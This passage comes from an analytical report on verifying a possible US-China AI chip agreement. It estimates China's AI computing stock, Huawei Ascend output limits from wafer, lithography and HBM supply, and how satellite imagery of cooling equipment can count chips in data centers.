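| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only the first three sources consist of chips inside China, and they total about 1.8 million H100e. Foreign-designed chips make up half of that. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-designed half, much of it presumably from chips built on TSMC dies.

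The purchases do not include the H200s that the US government began to allow in December 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those had entered mainland China by November 2026, fewer than the number of chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit of Megaspeed.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain source. The estimate combines known projects, such as a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, with a multiplier for projects nobody has found. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Malaysia does not require data centers to name their users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). People in the industry there estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves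 the Chinese market.

The ends of ChinaTalk's total range are almost exactly the sums of the four lower bounds and of the four upper bounds. That range would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

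The smuggling figure is particularly sensitive to new evidence. Before the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median estimate of 240,000 H100e smuggled in 2025. ChinaTalk raised its lower bound because of the indictment, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. The chips in that case had moved months before the indictment, and another case of that size could raise the estimate by a similar amount.

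### What Beijing may be able to learn

The Chinese government may be able to learn more about diverted chips than the American government can, which would reverse the usual inequality. The United States has to follow a chip through distributors and cloud companies in third countries, and it depends on those countries' governments for help. Cooperation has been patchy in both directions. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that their American counterparts had given them only limited information or assistance in a 2025 investigation involving Megaspeed, Teoh reports.

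Once the chips are in China, they can appear in ordinary paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings describe the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, although Moonshot disputes the filings. The 56 chips are a tiny number, but C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents. Chinese officials could also consult customs declarations and tax records that outsiders cannot see, or order companies to report the chips they have.

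The Chinese government publishes a national total for AI computing power, but the total does not show whether officials know which chips came in illegally. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures often do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It equals about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations.

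Beijing's advantage has limits. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, after Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025. A company that prefers Nvidia chips may therefore have reason to hide them from its own government too. Beijing still has more access than Washington, which cannot inspect a data center in Shanghai as Beijing can.

China's own declaration in a mutual count might therefore be the best available list of the chips the United States has lost track of. Beijing would have a reason not to make an honest declaration, because it could expose the buyers and their suppliers to American prosecution or sanctions.

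## Estimating Chinese chip output from lithography, wafers and memory

Outsiders can estimate Huawei's output from the parts that each Ascend chip needs. A 910C takes two logic dies, eight stacks of HBM and a slot on a packaging line. If Huawei has memory for only 300,000 of them, it can finish at most 300,000, however many dies SMIC delivers. In general:

Finished chips ≤ packaging yield × the smallest of:

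- good logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- chips that the packaging lines can start

The production limits implied by wafers and by memory can be far apart. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated for SemiAnalysis that SMIC could make enough dies in 2026 for more than 5 million 910Cs, while China's own memory makers could supply HBM for 300,000 at most. An estimate based only on wafers would have been about 17 times too high.

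### Scanners and exposures

Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC prints its 7-nanometer chips with an older kind, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. The number of wafers those scanners can process sets the outermost ceiling:

Wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

A scanner's rated speed counts every pass, and each wafer passes through many times, so estimating wafer output means dividing that speed by the number of passes per wafer. DUV light is too coarse to print the finest features in one exposure, so SMIC splits a layer's pattern over several, a technique called multipatterning. A 7-nanometer wafer can need up to 34 patterning steps this way, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware).

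ASML's NXT:1980Di scanner can do this work. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) reports a throughput of 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page advertises uptime above 97%. One scanner could therefore finish about 5,650 wafers in a 30-day month (275 × 720 × 0.97 ÷ 34).

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. If all of them matched the NXT:1980Di, they could process about a million 7-nanometer wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, less than a twentieth of that. The import count therefore gives a valid upper limit on China's 7-nanometer output, but the limit is nearly useless because Chinese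 fabs also need these machines for memory and older kinds of chip.

An outsider who knew exactly how many scanners SMIC uses for advanced chips could still be wrong about its wafer output by a factor of six, because scanners run below their rated speed and it is unclear how far below. At the rated speed, eight scanners would be enough for 45,000 wafers a month. The record for a later model is 4,600 wafers a day, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page, which is 30% fewer than 275 an hour around the clock. An analysis on SemiWiki suggests that extreme-ultraviolet machines either sit idle more than 60% of the time or average under 40 wafers an hour. If SMIC's DUV scanners averaged 40, it would need 53 of them.

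An analyst can learn more about growth from lithography. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that China can expand 7-nanometer production only with imported scanners, whose export the Dutch government controls, or with advanced DUV scanners of its own. China may be starting to make such scanners. Tom's Hardware describes an unconfirmed report of five Chinese-made immersion scanners, about 4% of the number ASML deploys in a year. Nobody has disclosed how many wafers an hour they process.

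### From wafers to working dies

Most estimates skip the scanners and start with wafers:

Good dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield

Geometry gives the number of dies per wafer. A wafer 300 millimeters across has an area of 70,686 square millimeters, enough on paper for 106 dies of 665 square millimeters, the approximate size of a 910C logic die. But rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. A standard approximation subtracts the partial dies at the edge:

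Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of each die. The second term subtracts 26 dies, which leaves about 80 candidates.

Yield is much harder to estimate. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, the chance that a die of area A has no defects is exp(−A × D). At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 51% of the 910C dies work, or about 41 per wafer. At 0.3, 14% work, or about 11 per wafer, so tripling the defect density cuts output by almost three quarters.

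Defects also tend to cluster. Several defects on one die ruin only that die, so for the same average density, clustering leaves more good dies elsewhere. Engineers use other formulas to allow for this. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), a study of the carbon cost of making AI chips, uses one called the Murphy model with 0.1 defects per square centimeter. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter for the degree of clustering. The three formulas give these results for a 665-square-millimeter die:

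| Yield formula | Good dies at 0.1 defects/cm² | Good dies at 0.3 defects/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Random defects: exp(−AD) | 41 | 11 |
| Murphy: ((1 − exp(−AD)) ÷ AD)² | 43 | 15 |
| Negative binomial: (1 + AD ÷ 2)⁻², with a clustering parameter of 2 | 45 | 20 |

The choice can nearly double the estimate when a process has many defects, as SMIC's probably does, but it hardly matters when defects are few.

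SMIC does not publish its defect density. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites Ascend yields between 5% and 20%, or four to 16 good dies per wafer. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that about 20% of the chips are fully functional, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The share that can be sold may be higher, because a company can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a weaker product. Tom's Hardware makes this point about Cambricon, whose largest dies reportedly also yield about 20%.

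Huawei's new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters instead of two of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, a wafer would give about 43 good dies of the smaller size, enough for 21 chips instead of five. But the 950 depends on a newer SMIC process, N+3. TechInsights took apart a phone processor made on N+3, and its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that the process would yield too poorly on large AI dies to be viable.

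The number of wafers is disputed too. SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 a month covers only 7 nanometers and below. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the 2025 figure at 30,000 to 50,000 for a much broader category, everything at 22 nanometers and below. Ownership and legal boundaries also make wafers harder to count. SemiAnalysis describes two buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them. One is under American sanctions for advanced logic, and the other can freely import tools because it officially makes only older chips. Huawei is also equipping a network of its own fabs, whose output would not appear in SMIC's figures.

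Phone processors compete with AI chips for these wafers. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says China makes over 50 million smartphone chips a year. If each is about the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020 and 70% of them work, they use about 13,000 wafers a month, more than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's total.

McGuire's generous assumptions for Huawei are that 30% of dies work, 75% of packages work, and half of the wafers go to Ascend chips. The pessimistic figures are 10%, 50% and 25%. At 45,000 wafers a month, the generous assumptions give 2.4 million 910Cs a year and the pessimistic ones give 270,000. That ninefold range, from the same number of wafers, covers nearly every published estimate of Huawei's output.

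Even the generous set includes the assumption that a year's wafers become chips in the same year. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. On that estimate, most of the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers started in 2025, when capacity was lower.

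### The foreign memory stockpile

Memory gives a tighter upper limit on chip output, because few companies make HBM and most of China's supply came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between Washington's announcement of export controls in December 2024 and their taking full effect. At eight stacks per 910C, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million chips.

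That figure assumes that every package works. A package fails if any of its parts is badly attached, so losses compound:

Packaging yield = (success rate per part) ^ (number of parts)

*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* assumes a 99% success rate per die. With two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, about 90% of packages would then work. CSIS's sources said only about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, which implies a success rate of about 97% per part. At a 75% packaging yield, the stockpile supports 1.2 million chips instead of 1.6 million.

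Epoch AI works out how much of the stockpile was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked:

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, at four stacks each | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, at eight stacks each | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

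After packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei could make only 150,000 more chips if it got 70% of the stockpile, but 410,000 if it got 90%.

Epoch AI then adds smuggled memory. Analysts suspect that sudden rises in the published monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products, came from restricted HBM bound for China. Epoch AI treats their revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and attributes 80% of the resulting memory to Huawei. For 2025, this is enough memory for about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the method "highly uncertain and speculative." By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, though they thought others might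 exist.

Estimates of memory made in China also start from wafers. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would overstate 2026 chip output, because CXMT reaches that rate only in December and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Correcting for both cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

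The number of chips also depends on how many memory stacks each one uses. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a SemiAnalysis projection of 2.2 million CXMT stacks in 2026, enough for 275,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. The 950DT, the high-bandwidth version of the Ascend 950, uses four, so the same supply would be enough for 550,000 before losses.

CXMT could also choose to make more HBM. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that CXMT's total capacity will reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, of which HBM would take less than a tenth. Converting more lines to HBM would require more equipment and leave fewer wafers for ordinary memory, whose prices have risen sharply. The maximum domestic HBM output therefore depends on a business decision as well as technical limits, and Beijing could influence that decision.

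### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. It builds up the 2026 figure from separate supplies of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
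| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, not a calculation from inputs. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT probably makes enough ordinary low-power memory to meet it. Epoch AI also notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the 950PR target and the newspaper's figure both seem to come from Huawei's own plans.

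Each 950 rates at about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s come to about 540,000 H100e. That leaves about 340,000 of Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e for the 910Cs, which make up 29% of the chips but 39% of the computing power. A large part of the 2026 total therefore depends on the least certain parts of the calculation, the leftover stockpile and the smuggling estimate.

### Why estimates for the same year disagree

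Some of the gap between the lowest and highest figures for 2025, 200,000 and 805,000, is real disagreement, but much of it comes from comparing different things:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 chips | None given | Capacity to make chips within China |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Up to 1 million dies, including those for about 300,000 910Cs | Up to 1.6 million dies, for 700,000 chips | Huawei's plans, including dies already in stock |
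| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | 250,000–300,000 chips | 2025: shipments, including chips with TSMC dies. 2026: limit set by CXMT's HBM |
| McGuire | 400,000 chips; high case 800,000 | 1 million chips; high case 2 million | Assumed production |
| Institute for Progress | 200,000–730,000 910C-equivalents | 310,000–800,000 910C-equivalents | Range of other analysts' production estimates |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Production, with 2026 modeled from memory supply |

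Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the department's figure as an upper limit. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's AI chip production capacity would be "at or below 200,000," as quoted by Swarajya. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) dropped the "at or below" and reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000." A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional panel on competition with China, specifies that the figure refers to chips Huawei could manufacture indigenously. This supports Epoch AI's suspicion that the figure excludes chips built on TSMC dies, which may have been most of the year's output.

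The Bloomberg story in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, mostly counts dies. Its figure of 1.6 million for 2026 is the number of dies in 600,000 910Cs, which have two each, and 100,000 of a planned successor, which has four. Reading it as a number of chips would more than double the planned output. For 2025, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of the million dies. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 chips, not far from SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

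McGuire argues in the ChinaTalk interview that Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 supports the government's figure of 200,000. But Bloomberg's figure includes dies from Huawei's inventory and leaves out the 910B, so the two may be close only by coincidence.

Secondhand figures introduce further errors. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give 805,000 for that year, and 250,000 to 300,000 is their estimate of how many chips memory supply would allow in 2026. McGuire also calls 800,000 double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its 805,000 figure three months earlier. The 750,000 in Wccftech's headline appears to be the total number of chips Huawei could build from about two million TSMC dies after packaging losses, rather than output for a particular year.

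Several of the estimates also depend on others. Epoch AI's 2025 figure, for example, depends on SemiAnalysis's. The Institute for Progress gives its range in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. Converted back to 910Cs, its low end for 2025 is the Commerce Department's 200,000, and its high end is SemiAnalysis's 805,000 with each 910B counted as half a 910C. The table's six rows therefore contain perhaps three independent estimates for 2025.

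Huawei's revenue is more consistent with the lower estimates of its chip output. Its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and should reach about $12 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that Arámburo summarized for Reuters. Dividing $7.5 billion by 800,000 chips gives about $9,400 each. The Institute for Progress's comparison of the 910C with an Nvidia chip implies a price near $30,000, at which Huawei would have sold only 250,000 chips. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would require an average price of $8,000, but Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT.

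Several factors could explain part of the gap. Huawei planned to keep about 100,000 910Cs in 2025 for its own cloud business and possibly for state projects, and those might bring in no chip revenue. The 910B and 950PR should cost less than the 910C and 950DT. The $12 billion covered only orders received by spring, and chips finished late in one year may sell in the next. Still, these factors seem too small to account for the difference between 250,000 and 800,000 chips. Either Huawei sells its chips for far less than analysts suppose, or the higher production estimates are too high.

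Both sides of the export control debate have reasons to prefer particular estimates of Chinese production. Nvidia gains if Washington believes Huawei is already a serious competitor, since that weakens the case for blocking Nvidia's sales. McGuire says the policy of allowing only chips slightly better than China's best encouraged the industry to exaggerate Chinese production. Defenders of export controls benefit from low estimates, which they can cite as evidence that the controls work. In December 2025 the White House approved H200 sales after reportedly considering estimates that 910C production would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to another letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Six months earlier, the administration had told Congress that the limit was 200,000.

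Old estimates also remain in use. In June 2026, Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee an eight-month-old range for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to about 235,000 to 606,000 H100e. Epoch AI's current estimate is 45% above the top of that range.

### How Huawei got past the memory limit

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 shows how even a careful upper limit can be too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall to about 300,000 chips unless more foreign HBM arrived. Epoch AI's estimate is five times that. The two forecasts agree fairly closely about domestic HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will support 240,000 chips. They differ because of what Huawei could use in its chips besides domestic HBM.

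Most of it comes from the 950PR, which probably uses a form of LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's specifications and a purported photograph, so it is not certain. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei accepted the lower bandwidth and aimed the chip at prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, where bandwidth matters less. A limit based on HBM applies only to chips that use it, and Huawei redesigned its product to avoid it.

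The other large gap comes from stockpiles. A ceiling for one year has to include the parts left over from earlier years:

Chips this year ≤ (parts in stock + parts made + parts imported) ÷ parts per chip

China made almost no HBM in 2025, so a ceiling based on that year's domestic production would have been close to zero. Yet Huawei shipped hundreds of thousands of chips that year, using Korean memory and dies obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. One remedy is to set the ceiling over several years. A stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks can make at most 1.6 million 910Cs, whenever Huawei uses them, so a mistake about timing changes the yearly counts but not the total. This works only if the analyst knows the size of the stockpile. Samsung's exports were unusually well documented, so other stockpiles may be harder to estimate.

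### Ceilings and counts

Huawei's true output may be far below even the lowest ceiling. The Institute for Progress pointed out in October 2025 that projections of Chinese output came mostly from models of factory capacity. Such models would have given the same ceiling even if SMIC had made no dies. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had by then found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Korea, yet SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs.

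Shortages are some evidence that Huawei is making nearly as many chips as it can. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). A company that can sell everything it makes has little reason to leave scarce parts unused, so its output should be near the limit set by the scarcest part. The admission does not identify that part, and an outsider would need to know which it is to estimate output.

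A calculated ceiling on output can limit how many chips China might be hiding, but it cannot show that China is hiding any. Suppose China declared that Huawei had made a million chips in a year for which American analysts had calculated a ceiling of 1.5 million. The gap of 500,000 would not be evidence of cheating, because Huawei's yields might have been lower than the analysts assumed. A declaration of 2 million would show that the ceiling was wrong.

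A treaty would also need the total for all Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon alone is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. Bernstein estimated that designers other than Huawei produced half as much as Huawei in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 80% for Huawei's share implies a quarter as much. Applying those ratios to Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100e for 2026 gives national totals of about 1.3 million and 1.1 million H100e.

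The national total is in one respect easier to bound than Huawei's share. The Chinese government reportedly rations SMIC's capacity to favor Huawei, and Epoch AI has to guess how much of CXMT's memory goes to each chip designer. That division matters less for an upper bound on the national total, because wafers or memory that Huawei doesn't get are available to Cambricon or another Chinese firm.

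## What satellites and intelligence can see of fabs and data centers

Wafer and memory supplies limit how many chips Huawei could have made, but they are indirect evidence of its output. Governments can gather more direct evidence by photographing sites from orbit, intercepting communications and recruiting insiders. Arms-control treaties protect some of these methods under the name "national technical means".

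### What the 1972 agreements protected

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither agreement let inspectors into the other country. Each side was to check compliance with its own "national technical means", a term the agreements didn't define but which chiefly meant photographic satellites.

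Nearly identical clauses in the two agreements protected these methods. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's methods, so it could not blind or jam a satellite that was checking compliance. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. The clauses covered only methods consistent with international law, so they did not protect spies or flights over another country's territory, such as those by the American U-2.

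The 1972 ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices. Every country encloses its fabs because dust ruins wafers, so a chip agreement that copied the ban with this exception would leave production lines out of sight. The ban would still stop a government from building a false roof over a data center's cooling towers to hide them from satellites.

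The negotiators had also picked something satellites could count. The Interim Agreement limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which are large and stay where they are, but not the missiles themselves, which a state can store indoors. AI chips are more like the missiles because they can also be stored indoors. China was not a party to either agreement, so the US and China would have to negotiate protection for satellites as part of a treaty on chips.

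### Counting chips from cooling equipment

Data centers are easier to assess from above than fabs because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China, the substation is often inside its own building.

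Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas then lead to a number of chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The first formula divides by an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The second formula includes the power used by the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI assumes that these components raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74.

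The cooling estimate can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the campus had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e by August 2026. Only two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI chips, so the estimate excludes the third.

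Satellite images also show when each building started running. A satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so only a turning fan leaves colored streaks in the picture. Water vapor above the cooling towers is another sign that a building is running.

| Image date | Evidence | Estimate for the campus |
|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 is finished and some of its fans are turning | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
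| March 5, 2026 | Vapor rises from Building 1; Building 4 has cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane stands over it | Unchanged |
| May 12, 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 4 and cars are parked outside | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 5 | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |

These are the latest possible dates. Building 4 could have started at any time in the 10 weeks between the March and May images, and Building 5 at any time in the 14 weeks after that. A government with its own satellites could narrow those gaps by photographing the site more often.

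Epoch AI relied on paperwork for the next building. The local government announced that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three months to install servers, which would bring the campus to 104,000 H100e in late December.

The estimated number of chips also depends on the share of racks in use, which can't be seen from orbit. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share across the Horinger area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the campus would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

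On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for Horinger by 9%, from 89,000 H100 equivalents to 81,000. It cut the estimated power from 184 MW to 170 MW and the estimated number of Ascend 910Cs from 118,000 to 104,700, and added 7,700 older 910Bs.

On the same day, Epoch AI made a much larger revision to its estimates for another Huawei site, at Wuhu. It barely changed its power estimate, from 199 MW to 197 MW, but cut its estimate of computing power from 97,000 H100e to 53,000. It had assumed that the site held only 910Cs, but now assumes a mixture of Huawei chips and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, which are much slower. The estimated number of 910Cs fell from 100,700 to 22,800. Anyone who used the earlier figure to check Huawei's production would probably have overcounted its 910Cs by nearly 78,000.

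### How large the errors are

Epoch AI finds that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that would mean a range of 121 to 238 MW, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100e if the assumptions about chips were exactly right. Those assumptions can be a larger source of error than the power estimate, as at Wuhu, where the earlier figure was 1.8 times the later one.

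Misidentifying a cooling system can produce a worse error. When the researchers first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that is far too much for a building of that size, and they might have missed one half as large. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover standard Amazon data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

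Using these estimates to check production is partly circular. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site holds, it infers them from its own estimates of which chips the owner has bought. Its researchers try to use only the parts of that dataset that do not depend on their data center work. But an analyst who tested Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output against its estimate for Horinger would still be comparing two figures that share some assumptions.

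With that caution, data centers can provide a minimum estimate of chip production to go with the maximum from wafers and memory. Horinger's 104,700 910Cs are about a sixth of the 610,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. If analysts could identify enough other sites, they could add up the chips in them to get that minimum. It would lag behind production by months, since Huawei has to ship and install the chips before a site's fans start running.

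Imagery is more useful if the other side has declared which chips a site holds. If China declared 112,000 Ascend chips at Horinger and named the models, American analysts could calculate how much power those chips need and check whether the cooling equipment matched. They would no longer have to guess the chip type, which was the largest source of error at Wuhu. They might notice if the declaration left out half the chips, but they would miss an omission of a tenth.

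### What two case studies found

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what analysts can learn from ordinary daylight images of two sites. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's data center project, so the study is not an independent test of the project's method.

The first site is a 100 MW data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed soil and the outline of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." It had promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion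 of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images better.

The second site is Colossus, a data center that xAI built in Memphis. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one new substation there. A later image showed a second substation of about the same size, so the author inferred another 150 MW, which the utility's announcement broadly confirmed. The estimate from cooling equipment was less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

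Colossus is also a small example of enforcement. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, the company removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This worked because the limit applied to large objects that, like missile silos, stand outdoors.

The Federation concludes that imagery is better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. Images of an open foundation can even show where the rows of racks will go. Once the roof is on, the racks and chips are hidden, and parked cars show little except that staff are at work. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts would struggle to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The Federation answers that broad estimates of capacity are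 still worth having. Epoch AI's record supports both views, since its power estimates have mostly held up but its guesses about chip types sometimes have not.

### Searching for hidden data centers

Researchers can observe a site they already know about much more easily than one a government is hiding. The Federation doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers in imagery without knowing where to look, because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched that county and recognized the buildings.

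A government can afford to photograph a whole country by satellite. The Federation gives a minimum price of about $15 per square kilometer for commercial imagery. At that price, a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. Examining the images is harder. The Federation thinks software might eventually do this, but it would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

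Proposals for AI treaties therefore combine satellites with other sources. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence to find unauthorized data centers. The Federation recommends imagery as one element of verification and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team of imagery analysts. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about finding secret sites.

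Epoch AI's coverage gives a rough idea of how likely researchers are to find a data center. As of December 3, 2026, it estimates that the 99 sites it tracks hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of these sites are in the United States, where permits and company statements help researchers find them, and few of the owners were trying to hide them. Researchers with the same tools would presumably do worse at finding a secret site in China. Intelligence agencies have better tools, but no government has published its success rate.

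The kind of chip also affects how easily a data center can be hidden. Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, needs about 0.84 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's figures of 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. At those rates, China would need about 210 MW to run 100,000 H100e on Ascend chips but only 85 MW on the newest Nvidia chips. Epoch AI warns that it probably misses many sites under 100 MW, so smuggled American chips would be easier to hide than the same computing power from Huawei.

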